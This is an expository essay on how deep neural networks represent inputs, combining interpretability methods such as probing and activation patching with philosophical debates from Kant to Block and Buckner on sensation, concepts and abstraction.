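# Raw input and learned abstraction in the representations of deep neural networks

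## What do "raw input" and "abstraction" mean inside a neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that converts an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many numerical steps called layers. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and this list is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

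Researchers study what information about the input these representations keep, drop and make easier to find. They draw on neuroscience, information theory and philosophy, where the distinction between sensing a thing and having a concept of it long predates computers. They often use the words "raw" and "abstract", but neither has an obvious meaning when applied to a representation, which is a list of numbers.

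### What enters the network

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Most current vision models are transformers, which process a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and pass information between them through an operation called attention. Huang and Chang (2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) trained one such model, ViT-B/32, to count objects. The model cuts the image into square patches 32 pixels wide, so each patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A learned matrix converts these into a vector of 768 numbers, the model adds a code for the patch's position, and twelve layers then revise the vector. An additional vector, the CLS token, does not correspond to any patch. It collects information from the whole image, and the model uses it to produce the answer.

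A language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its main training task is to predict the next token from those before it (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025). A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each number and then proceeds much as the vision model does, with one vector per token at every layer. The vector for one token or one patch at one layer is called a hidden state. For a text of T tokens, the hidden states of a layer form a table with T rows, in the notation of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). In the usual design, attention runs only backwards, so row t depends only on the first t tokens.

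Neither input is raw in a strict sense. Before a photograph reaches the network, the camera has filled in colours that its sensor did not measure, corrected the white balance and usually compressed the result. Software then resizes the picture and normalises the pixel values, which means rescaling them to a standard range. This handling leaves traces in the representations. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of 47 vision models to detect how each picture had been processed. With models that had learned to match images to captions, a classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with over 80% accuracy, against about 17% for guessing. The researchers also tested whether classifiers could identify the camera's maker, after blacking out the central 95% of each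 photograph so that the subject matter would not give the answer away. Accuracy was still above 20% for every caption-matching model, against 11% for guessing.

Text is processed even more before it reaches the model. A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects which strings were frequent in some collection of documents, and a rare word may be split into pieces that match neither its syllables nor its roots. The model then has to reassemble the word, a process researchers call detokenization. Each token is represented by its number in the vocabulary, which carries no information about spelling. A vision model must also form the category "dog" from edges and fur in a grid of light measurements, while a language model receives the word "dog", which is already a category chosen by a person. "Raw input" is thus a relative term for whatever numbers enter the first layer, and those numbers are much closer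 to a sensory signal for images than for text.

### Recoverable, readable, used

Saying that a layer "contains" the colour of a car can mean three different things. The information is recoverable if some decoder, however complicated, can extract it from the representation. It is readable if a simple linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, can extract it. It is used if changing it in the representation changes what the model does.

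Information theory explains why the gap between recoverable and readable matters. Under Shannon's standard measure, no calculation on a signal can increase the information that the signal carries about something else. The pixels therefore hold at least as much information about the label as any later layer does, and a hundred layers of processing look like a waste of effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer with the case of an intercepted message in cipher. To an adversary with unlimited computing power it is as informative as the plain text, and to everybody else it is nearly worthless. They propose to measure information relative to a family V of permitted decoders:

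I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the smallest average error (in log-probability) that any decoder in V can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error when the decoder sees X. If V includes every possible decoder, the formula reduces to Shannon's quantity. If V includes only linear decoders, the formula roughly measures what "readable" means here, and its value can rise from layer to layer. On this account, recognition raises it for the photograph just as decryption does for the message.

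To find out how much of an input can be recovered from a representation, researchers train a reconstruction decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the original image or text. A failed reconstruction may only mean that the decoder was weak, and a convincing one may include plausible details that the decoder learned from other examples. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same final hidden state. In principle, that state therefore identifies the whole text, though this does not make any particular fact about the text easy to extract. Their practical method for recovering the text needs the hidden states at all positions of a layer. At each position, it tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces the observed state.

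Researchers test readability with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could learn to work out the property by itself, and they would then wrongly attribute the result to the network. Results also depend on how the researcher words the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they classified it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

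A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it finds. To test that, the experimenter must intervene on activations, altering part of a representation in mid-calculation and observing the output. In activation patching, the most common form, the replacement comes from a run on another input. Huang and Chang applied probes and patching to the same counting model and found that the two often disagreed. They took an image with two objects and a copy with one object erased, and moved the hidden state of the remaining object from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers this changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes could extract little about the count from object patches there. In the last layers probes could extract the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching those hidden states did not change the answer. The count was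 also readable from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token only took effect near the end. The setting is narrow (one model, black shapes on a grid, 20 sets of images for patching), but it is enough to show that the information a probe can read and the information the model uses can differ in both directions. The middle-layer signal that changed the answer may be some intermediate quantity rather than the count itself.

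Language models also show this gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still found the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. This shows that the information was present in that layer, but the probe had been trained on correct answers, so it does not show that the model was close to answering correctly. An older method, amnesic probing, removes the information a probe relies on from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that work found no reliable link between how well a probe performs and how much the property matters to the task.

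Some philosophers of the field call activations a "representation" only if they pass these tests. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) follow the philosopher Harding and require that the activations carry information about a property, that the model use that information, and that misrepresentation be possible, so that an intervention can make the model treat an input as having a property it lacks. Most engineers use the word more loosely, for any list of activations.

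### Abstraction as invariance

"Abstraction" comes from the Latin *abstrahere*, to drag away, as Doimo (2025) notes in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. The oldest way to measure abstraction is by what a representation discards. A representation is invariant to a change in the input if it stays the same despite that change, for instance when a dog moves from the left of the picture to the right. Doimo found something similar in ResNet152, a vision network with 152 layers. Its early layers remove structure that is irrelevant to classification. Groupings by category emerge much later, with animals separating from objects around layer 97 and the final classes forming around layer 140.

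A network that produced the same numbers for every image would be perfectly invariant but useless, so defining abstraction as invariance requires specifying which changes should matter and which should not. The definition also ties abstraction to the loss of information. *Neural population geometry* (2021) reviews recordings from the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus that give reason to doubt this link, because they point to codes that achieve abstraction without simply discarding the other variables.

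### Abstraction as a direction that keeps its meaning

Under the alternative definition, abstraction depends on how a representation arranges its contents. For example, a representation might encode four animals with two numbers each, placing a black cat at (0,0), a white cat at (1,0), a black dog at (0,1) and a white dog at (1,1). A "dog" readout fitted only to the black animals classifies an animal as a dog if its second number is above ½. This rule also works for the white animals without further training, because the step from cat to dog is (0,1) for both colours. The dog readout is therefore invariant to colour, although the representation is not, since its first number still encodes colour.

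If the white dog moves to (1,−1), the old readout classifies it as a cat because its second number is −1. Resetting the threshold to the midpoint of the white animals doesn't fix this, and it also causes the white cat to be classified as a dog. Species is still recoverable, because all four animals occupy different points and a decoder with a list of the four positions would name each of them correctly. But species is no longer readable, because no single straight line separates dogs from cats. The midpoint between the two dogs is (½,0), which is also the midpoint between the two cats, and a line cannot have the same point on both of its sides. Colour is still readable.

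Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn this idea into a score. They measure the direction of a concept separately in two contexts and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions, α. For the species of the four animals α is 1 before the move and −1 after it. The score predicts how well a probe from one context works in the other. With the threshold re-centred, and under mild assumptions, the error rate is about

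Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, σ is the spread of the readout's scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At α = 0 the probe is guessing, and below 0 it is wrong more often than right. Brains supply an example of the inverted case. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a decoder that learned left from right on activity for a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on activity for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on activity for the prey not chosen, which is well below one half and reflects a reversed axis.

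Trained networks rarely reach α = 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the pixel grid, levelled off well below that value on pictures of simple coloured shapes. In DINOv3, a large vision transformer, the score for shape rose from layer to layer. Abstraction in this sense is a matter of degree, and each score applies to one concept in one pair of contexts at one layer.

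The general claim behind the example is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features (properties they respond to) as directions in the space of their activations. The best-known illustration is that, in word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee and colleagues note that such results depend heavily on the test. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early collection but under 30% in a larger one. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form looks false, since several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a feature that fails the test. Lee and colleagues therefore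 want every such claim to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether it means that a property can be linearly decoded or that the model uses it. This is a sensible standard that much of the literature does not meet.

A layer can store far more features than it has activations, but the directions that represent them are then crowded and interfere with one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a feature is stored as a direction from whether a linear readout can access it. One tool for this situation is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its users don't have to name the features beforehand, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they have already assumed that features are linear and that few are active at once.

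Using a similarity matrix requires no assumption about directions. Researchers record the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs and compare the resulting table with one from another layer, another model or a human subject. The comparison needs a baseline, because even randomly chosen parts of a representation can produce correlated tables. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared a model's arrangement of numerical values across conditions in this way, and the tables correlated at 0.765 in the part of the representation under study and at 0.545 in randomly chosen parts of the same size. In the example of the four animals, the white dog's move changes its distance from the black dog in the matrix from 1 to about 2.2.

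## How have philosophers separated sensation from concepts?

A similarity matrix records how a network arranges its inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network has concepts. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this question since the eighteenth century. Some distinguish sensation from concepts by how a mind holds information, while others do so by what a mental state can justify, and the two groups often misunderstand each other.

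### Kant, Sellars and the given

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), assigned sensing and thinking to separate capacities. Sensibility provides intuitions, which are representations that relate directly to a single thing. The understanding provides concepts, which are general. The concept "dog" relates to a particular dog only through features that many dogs share. Kant used "sensation" more narrowly, for the effect of an object on the senses, which an intuition also orders in space and time. He held that knowledge needs both capacities, because thoughts without intuitions are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind. Scholars still disagree about whether a blind intuition represents nothing or represents something that the person cannot yet judge. The computer scientist Richard Evans has developed a system based on Kant's scheme, while the philosopher Cameron Buckner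 defends a rival empiricist view.

Wilfrid Sellars attacked a different picture in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Many empiricists wanted knowledge to rest on sensory episodes that count as knowledge by themselves, before the person has learned any concept. Sellars called this supposed foundation "the given" and argued that its defenders accept three claims that cannot all be true:

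- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- Everybody has to learn how to know facts such as "this is red".

Sellars rejected the claim that sensing is already knowing. In his example, a tie seller named John discovers that a tie that looks green under the shop's electric light is blue in daylight, and he learns to say that a tie merely looks green. To say this, he must already have the concept of being green and know in what light people can tell a tie's color. Sellars accepted that people have sensations, but he held that sensations cause thoughts without being reasons for them. This is probably why Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, lists him both among those who think perception is conceptual and among those who think it is not.

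### Does experience need concepts to justify belief?

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that a perceiver's state can represent the world even if the perceiver lacks the concepts needed to describe it. His best-known example was colour, since people can tell apart far more shades than they have concepts for. He set a stricter standard for thought, the generality constraint, which requires thinkers to be able to recombine the concepts in their thoughts. A person who can think "the kettle is hot" and "the stone is heavy" must also be able to think "the kettle is heavy" and "the stone is hot". Someone who couldn't would not have grasped the separate concepts.

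John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that nonconceptual content could not support belief in the way Evans needed. To justify a belief, an experience must stand in a rational relation to it, and McDowell held that only conceptual states can do so. A bare impact on the senses would at most excuse the belief by explaining how the person came to have it. He concluded that a perceiver's conceptual capacities are already active in experience, although the perceiver does not choose to exercise them. A person can then judge exactly what they see, for example that the cup is red.

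Fine shades of colour are a difficulty for this view. McDowell answered that a person looking at a shade can have a concept of precisely that shade, based on an ability to recognise it again. Block objects that memory for perceived qualities is coarser than perception, so this ability would not capture every difference that people see. Christopher Peacocke also objected that nobody can already have a recognitional concept of a shade when first seeing it. McDowell could reply that the concept and the experience arise together, but Block doubts this because he holds that a representation usable in reasoning takes substantially longer to form than a percept.

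### Block's three marks of perception

Block, a philosopher at New York University, approaches the question through experiments, nearly all on vision. He holds that perception is by nature iconic, nonpropositional and nonconceptual, and that cognition (thinking, reasoning, deciding) can have these properties but need not.

A representation is iconic, in his sense, if it belongs to a family of representations whose differences match differences in the world by degree. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, gives the example of a thermometer, in which higher and lower columns of mercury mirror higher and lower temperatures. The differences between the words "red" and "green" don't match the differences between the colours in this way. A change in the world must alter the representation by a corresponding amount, and a change in the representation must likewise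 alter what it represents. An iconic representation need not resemble a picture. For example, neurons might represent duration by how fast they fire, and a rate of 50 spikes per second does not have a rate of 17 as a part, even though a long duration contains shorter ones.

Block argues that perception is nonpropositional because it has no logical structure. A person can see a tomato as red but cannot see it simply as not blue, or as either red or green. An opponent could object that perception consists of simple propositions without "not" or "or". Block replies that perception can be complex in other ways. For example, people can see the average size of a group of shapes, or that one cloud has more dots than another but is less dense. The opponent would have to explain why perception lacks only logical complexity.

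Block also cites an experiment that showed a masculine face to one eye and a feminine face to the other. Viewers who attended to details such as the eyes saw the two faces alternate, while viewers who attended to gender saw a single androgynous face. If the two percepts were the propositions "there is a man's face" and "there is a woman's face", they would conflict equally in both conditions. Block grants that this argument is not conclusive, since the propositions might concern smaller details.

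Block's case for nonconceptual perception depends on defining a concept as an element of thought that functions in reasoning, problem-solving and decisions. On this definition, a perceiver can sort things into categories without using concepts, as long as the categories have no such function. He cites the colour vision of infants aged about six to eleven months as an example.

By four to six months, infants can tell colours apart nearly as well as adults. They look towards a disk whose colour differs from the background, and they look faster when the two colours belong to different categories than when they differ by the same amount within one category. Infants also lose interest in a repeated colour and regain interest when a new one appears. With this method, researchers have identified five colour categories in infants, and four of the five boundaries match common boundaries in the world's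 languages.

But infants of this age do not normally form expectations about colour. In an experiment by Teresa Wilcox, a ball passed behind a screen barely wide enough to hide it, and a box came out. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at this, a sign of surprise. They did not look longer when a red ball went in and a green one came out until they were eleven and a half months old. Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall showed twelve-month-olds a disk and a triangle that emerged from behind a screen one after the other and went back. When the screen rose, the infants looked longer if an object had changed shape, but not if it had changed colour. To notice the change in shape, they had to remember the disk for about four seconds, which in Block's view requires working memory, the short-term store that reasoning draws on.

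This evidence is limited because adults also miss colour changes in some displays of this kind, as Block acknowledges, and brief training can remove the effect in infants. For example, after watching a red cup pour salt and a green cup pound a peg, some infants as young as seven and a half months looked longer at the ball that changed colour. Block therefore claims only that infants do not normally apply colour concepts when they see. A study of rule learning also supports this claim, but only weakly, because its colour finding is a null result from a doctoral thesis. Twelve-month-olds in the study learned that two objects of the same shape predicted a toy on one side, but showed no significant learning of the equivalent rule for colour.

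Block's evidence from adults includes a stroke patient, formerly an expert on car paint, who could still sort colours into categories at the low end of the normal range but had great difficulty naming them. Correct answers on one task did not predict correct answers on the other. The infant studies are better evidence, because the same children used shape but not colour in the same task, which a general weakness of memory or attention would not explain.

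If Block is right, having a category is not enough for having a concept. Most people hear "b" and "d" as different sounds without any concept of a phoneme, the linguist's unit of speech sound. Similarly, Doimo found that images of the same class cluster together in the late layers of ResNet152. By the same reasoning, this clustering is evidence that the network has a category, but it does not show that the network can reason about, for example, dogs.

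### Critics of the border

Beck (2024), in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that some thinking has all three of Block's marks. His example is the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre to collect nectar. If it returns to a flower too early, there is nothing to drink, and if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. Beck proposes that the bird multiplies the rate at which the flower refills by the time since it was last empty. The bird cannot perceive the nectar from that far away, and approximate magnitudes are enough for the calculation, so it doesn't involve propositions.

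Block argues that perception lacks logical structure and so is not propositional. Infants are a problem for this argument too, because those younger than 17 months fail even the simplest tests of reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". By the same standard, their thinking is not propositional either. Hill (2024) similarly objects in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* that large parts of cognition constitutively involve or depend on iconic representations.

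Beck concludes that Block's border is real but separates propositional thought from everything else, including much of cognition. Block comes close to accepting this when he considers restricting his border to "propositional and conceptual cognition". Beck proposes to separate perception from cognition in general by stimulus-dependence, so that a state is perceptual if present stimulation of the senses sustains it. A person who closes their eyes in Times Square stops seeing it but can go on thinking about it. Block had objected that the judgments people make while looking depend on the stimulus just as much. Beck answers that such judgments need the stimulus to begin but not to continue. In newer work with Casey O'Callaghan, he also allows one capacity to be both perceptual and cognitive. On this view, the capacity to represent a couch moving through a doorway is perceptual when a person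 watches the couch and cognitive when the person imagines it.

Gross questions whether perception is always iconic. Block's definition of iconic representation requires differences of degree, but people also see something as a face or hear a sound as "b", and these seem to be all-or-nothing. Block could drop the degrees and require only that representations form a space that mirrors relations in the world. A map, for example, can show which state a place is in, even though being in a state is not a matter of degree. This looser definition would cover phonemes, but it's less clear that it would cover seeing something as an object, because "object" may not belong to a family of neighbouring properties. If a family of one were enough, words would also count as iconic.

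### Four tests for a network

Block's evidence comes from living perceivers, and he is less certain about what follows for robots. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Firestone and Phillips (2023) ask whether his experimental signatures of perception extend to artificial systems. The following tests apply the philosophers' divisions to neural networks. This extension is inferred from their definitions, and none of them proposed it.

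| Test | A representation or network passes if | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-like format | distances between representations match differences between inputs, and graded changes to a representation cause graded changes in the output | Yes, for properties that come in degrees |
| Dependence on the present input | the representation disappears when the experimenter removes the input | Yes, once the experimenter has defined "present input" |
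| Free recombination | the network handles new combinations of familiar parts | Yes, if the experimenter knows the training data |
| Role in inference | changing the representation changes conclusions as a rule of reasoning requires | Partly |

A network represents a property in an iconic, or picture-like, format only if the distances between its representations match the differences in the property; being readable by a probe is not enough. Suppose a network represents lines tilted by 0°, 10°, 20° and 30° with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. This code is iconic because the representations of 0° and 30° are three times as far apart as those of 0° and 10°, which matches the tilts. Now suppose the network instead has four activations and sets a different one to 1 for each tilt, leaving the others at 0. Any two of these representations are √2 apart, so their distances carry no information about which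 tilts are close. The second code is therefore not iconic, although the tilt is as readable as in the first, since a linear readout with the weights 0, 10, 20 and 30 recovers every angle exactly.

Passing this test would not make a layer perceptual. Some language models represent the weekdays in a circle that mirrors their order, yet these models have no senses, and Block does not treat iconicity as sufficient for perception. Gross adds that a more active "b" representation need not mean that the sound is "b" to a greater degree, since the activation could express confidence. A graded "dog" activation in a vision model could likewise represent how doglike the image is or express confidence that it shows a dog. To find out which, an experimenter would have to vary the image's resemblance to a dog and its clarity separately.

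Beck's criterion gives odd results for networks that run once per input. An image classifier computes every activation from the current picture and keeps nothing afterwards, so its final label would count as perceptual as much as its first layer. The test is more informative for a model that takes in a picture and then writes about it. The experimenter would have to stop later tokens from attending to the stored hidden states of the picture's patches, because deleting the picture before the model starts writing would leave those states in place. The experimenter could then check whether, for example, the colour of a car is still readable and affects the text. Even then, the result depends on whether the whole stored context counts as present input, because if it does, no hidden state in a language model is independent of that input.

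An experimenter can apply the generality constraint by withholding combinations from training. Twenty objects and ten colours make 200 pairs, and a network trained on 150 of them, with every object and every colour included, should handle the other 50. Scenes with several objects make the test harder. If a network only added up its vectors for red, square, blue and circle, a red square beside a blue circle would give the same total as a blue square beside a red circle. The test is also hard to apply to large language models, because outsiders seldom know which combinations the training text contained.

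The ability to recombine perceived features is weaker evidence of concepts than it may seem. Block accepts that an infant of four to six months who can see a red square over a blue circle can also see a blue square over a red circle, but he denies that the infant is using colour concepts, because it cannot use colour in reasoning.

Inference is therefore the most important of the four tests, and also the hardest to carry out. Evidence that a network uses a property does not show that it draws inferences from it, since infants use colour to direct their eyes without inferring anything from it. In a stricter experiment, a researcher would give a language model the premises "the ball is in the red box or the blue box" and "it is not in the red box". The researcher would then replace the representation of "red" in the second premise with that of "blue", check whether the answer changes from the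 blue box to the red one, and repeat the test with other contents.

Consistent success would show that the model's states behave like premises, but not that they are premises. A smoke detector relies on the fact that smoke blocks light, as the philosopher Nico Orlandi has observed, but it does not use that fact as a premise. Block also stresses that a representation is propositional only relative to a system, so even pennies could function as premises in a machine that used them in the right way. On this view, a vector taken out of its network is neither conceptual nor nonconceptual, and studying its geometry cannot replace studying what the network does with it.

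### Causes and reasons

For Sellars, calling a state knowledge means placing it in the "space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, rather than describing it. McDowell's question also concerns justification. If an experimenter established that a vision model's representation of red causes the answer "red", both philosophers could accept this and still ask whether the representation gives the model a reason for its answer. Sellars would have considered even a complete set of results irrelevant to that question, because measurements of activations describe causes, and describing more causes does not provide a justification.

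Nonconceptualists deny that perceptions must themselves be reasons. Block, following Tyler Burge, holds that perceptions are grounds for reasons, meaning that a creature with concepts can form a reason from what it sees, although the seeing is not itself a premise. An infant who sees red has a reason to believe something about colour only in a loose sense, because it could not use that reason until its conceptual abilities developed further.

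A defender of McDowell might respond that infants are outside the space of reasons and therefore do not really perceive colour. Block's evidence that they do is that they get bored with a colour, prefer new ones and would rather look at a normally coloured face than a blue one. He adds that science should settle what perception is, just as it settled that whales are not fish. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that infants see colours, but it does not address Sellars's main claim, because biologists do not discover what counts as a good reason. A network could thus pass all four tests without satisfying McDowell. If a network's states failed the test of inference, they would not be concepts for Block and could not justify beliefs for McDowell, because they could not enter into reasoning.

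## How can layers of simple operations turn pixels into categories?

The late layers of an image classifier place photographs of chairs close together, even though a chair seen from the front shares few pixel values with the same chair seen from above. Empiricist philosophers faced a similar problem. They hold that general ideas come from experience, so they had to explain how people form such ideas when experience presents only particular things.

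### Locke's triangle

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), asked how people form the general idea of a triangle. The idea has to cover triangles with equal and unequal sides, with and without a right angle, and he concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this as an idea nobody could have. He and David Hume proposed that people think about one particular triangle and let it stand for the others, ignoring its size and exact angles. But a person who does this must already know which features to ignore and which examples are typical. Hume attributed the choice of suitable ideas to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that nobody could explain.

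Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argues that deep convolutional networks supply the missing explanation. He starts from the idea that abstraction is invariance. This works well for mathematical properties such as number, since a set of seven stones has seven members in whatever order someone counts them. The idea fails for everyday categories such as chairs, because no visible feature is common to all chairs. Buckner therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree. On his definition, one representation is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the "nuisance variation" that makes those tasks hard, such as changes in size, position and rotation. He calls the process that builds this tolerance "transformational abstraction".

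Buckner borrows a picture from the neuroscientists DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, who compare the categories in raw visual input to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The layers of a network gradually unfold the sheets until a flat cut can separate them. The information needed to identify the category is already in the pixels, and the unfolding makes it easier to read out. Buckner uses this picture to defend Locke, arguing that the general idea of a triangle could be a region in the space of activations rather than a mental image with contradictory features. The region would contain every kind of triangle without having angles itself.

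### An edge detector on six pixels

Buckner attributes the unfolding to a few simple operations repeated over many layers. Convolution slides a small set of weights across the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Rectification sets negative results to zero. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest result in each neighbourhood.

A row of six pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for light, is enough to show how filtering and pooling work. The filter has the weights −1 and 1, so it subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Pooling then takes the maximum of the first three differences and the maximum of the last two.

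| Row of pixels | Differences | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |

The first two rows have the same pooled code, which records that an edge is present but not its exact position. In the third row the edge has crossed into the next neighbourhood and the code changes, so pooling only tolerates shifts within a neighbourhood. A step from light to dark would give −1, which the rectifier sets to 0, so this filter detects only steps from dark to light. A second filter with the weights 1 and −1 detects steps from light to dark.

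A second layer can combine the two. Suppose one unit adds the rising-edge code for the first neighbourhood to the falling-edge code for the second, subtracts 1 and rectifies the result. It gives 1 for the rows 0,1,1,1,0,0 and 0,0,1,1,1,0 and 0,0,0,1,0,0, which all show a light bar, and 0 for every row in the table. The unit detects a bar even when its width and position vary somewhat, although nobody gave it a definition of a bar. It still misses 0,1,0,0,0,0, because both edges of that bar lie in the first neighbourhood. In Buckner's account, further layers build angles from lines and whole figures from angles in the same way, and training finds the weights.

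The filter also needs only two weights, while a layer that connected all six pixels to all five outputs would need 30. For edge detection in full-size images, Buckner cites an estimate that convolution is roughly 60,000 times more efficient than a traditional network. A traditional network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but nobody could train one to do this job in practice.

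His main evidence is that such networks succeed at tasks that once seemed to require human abstraction. In a standard 2012 collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, chairs were the hardest to find, and the networks of the time found them with an accuracy of 50 to 70%. He also points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong older program, when its look-ahead search was switched off and convolutional networks alone chose the moves. AlphaGo receives Go positions as symbols, so this kind of abstraction is not restricted to vision. These successes do not show that pooling is the reason the networks work.

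Buckner also answers Hume's question about where suitable examples come from by saying that a network can run the transformations backwards and generate a particular chair from the general category. Pooling makes this harder because the code (1,0) in the example could come from an edge in any of three places. A generator has to choose one, and real systems learn which choices are plausible.

### Does finding similarities presuppose the concept?

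In his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), Edmund Husserl attacked the empiricist theory of abstraction with an argument that also applies to networks that learn from similarities. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a blue triangle in shape, so to extract "triangle" from examples, a learner must group them by shape. If it needs the concept of shape to do so, the explanation is circular. If it instead picks out shape by comparing resemblances with one another, it needs to know in what respect those resemblances are alike, and the same problem recurs without end.

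The difficulty is also practical. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, give the example of a finite set of photographs that a person has labelled "kitchen". The same set could equally represent "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and it does not determine which concept is meant unless it covers all the ways kitchens can vary.

A reply can be drawn from Buckner's account. In a trained classifier, the labels and the architecture determine which resemblances count. If the network classifies a red triangle as a square, training adjusts the weights. Pooling reduces the effect of small shifts in position even before training. The network can therefore sort by shape without a concept of shape, as a sieve sorts stones by size without a concept of size, so the regress never starts. But this reply moves part of the problem to the people who labelled the pictures,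 who already had the concept. Training without labels reduces the dependence on people but doesn't end it, since the designers usually decide which alterations of a picture, such as cropping, should leave its representation unchanged.

Another gap, suggested by W. V. Quine's work, is between responding to similar things and referring to objects. For Quine, reference also requires using expressions such as "same", "another" and "every". How strongly a picture resembles pictures of dogs does not determine whether it shows one dog or two, or whether today's dog is the one from yesterday. A hybrid system might close this gap by adding a symbolic component that applies identity, negation and plurals to the categories the network has learned.

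This objection limits Buckner's 2018 account more than it refutes it. He aims to explain only how an individual comes to represent categories, and he sets aside concepts in the sense of the logician Gottlob Frege, which require objective standards of correctness and agreement between people. Under Block's distinction between having a category and having a concept, Buckner's account would be about having categories.

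### Critics of the later theory

Buckner defended a more ambitious view in his 2023 book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, which covers memory, imagination and attention as well as perception. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 meeting of philosophers and psychologists, disputes his treatment of imagination. Jerry Fodor had asked what in Hume's theory causes somebody who hears a bell to think of food. Buckner's answer relies on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new pictures of a category. The commentary objects that getting from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a bell differs from getting from bells to food. This seems correct, but Buckner could give a simpler answer, since the weights of any trained network carry the effects of past pairings into later processing.

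The commentary's other objection concerns new combinations of familiar concepts, for which Buckner relies on transformers. It cites tests of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. CLIP handled phrases about one object, such as "red cube", with over 92% accuracy. It scored 31.4% on new combinations of two objects ("red cube and blue sphere") and 0% on new combinations that depend on order ("cube behind cylinder"). In a test of the image generator DALL-E 2, human raters found that only 22.2% of the pictures matched the relation in the prompt. These results show that a model can be very good at categories but very poor at relations, though the models are old and the figures don't indicate what current image generators can do.

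The edge detector shows how this can happen. The row 0,1,0,0,0,0 has a light spot and the row 1,0,1,1,1,1 has a dark one. Both contain a rising and a falling edge within the first neighbourhood, in opposite orders. Pooling ignores position within a neighbourhood, so it discards this order. Each of the two filters then gives (1,0) for both rows, and no later layer can distinguish the light spot from the dark one. Real networks have many overlapping filters, so they may avoid this loss, and it may not have caused CLIP's errors.

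### Abstraction without pooling layers

Most vision transformers have no max-pooling layers, so Buckner's account applies to them only in part. A vision transformer multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix, much as a convolution reuses one filter, and attention can replace pooling. Attention gives each patch a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses these to average the patches' values.

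Suppose the five differences in the edge example are the values of five patches, and each patch's score is five times its value. If the edge is in the second patch, the scores are 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. That patch gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97, and the output is also about 0.97. This is true wherever the edge is, so the operation tolerates shifts along the whole row, while max-pooling tolerates them only within a neighbourhood. But a transformer has to learn this tolerance, because its attention scores can also depend on position, whereas a convolutional network has some tolerance before training begins.

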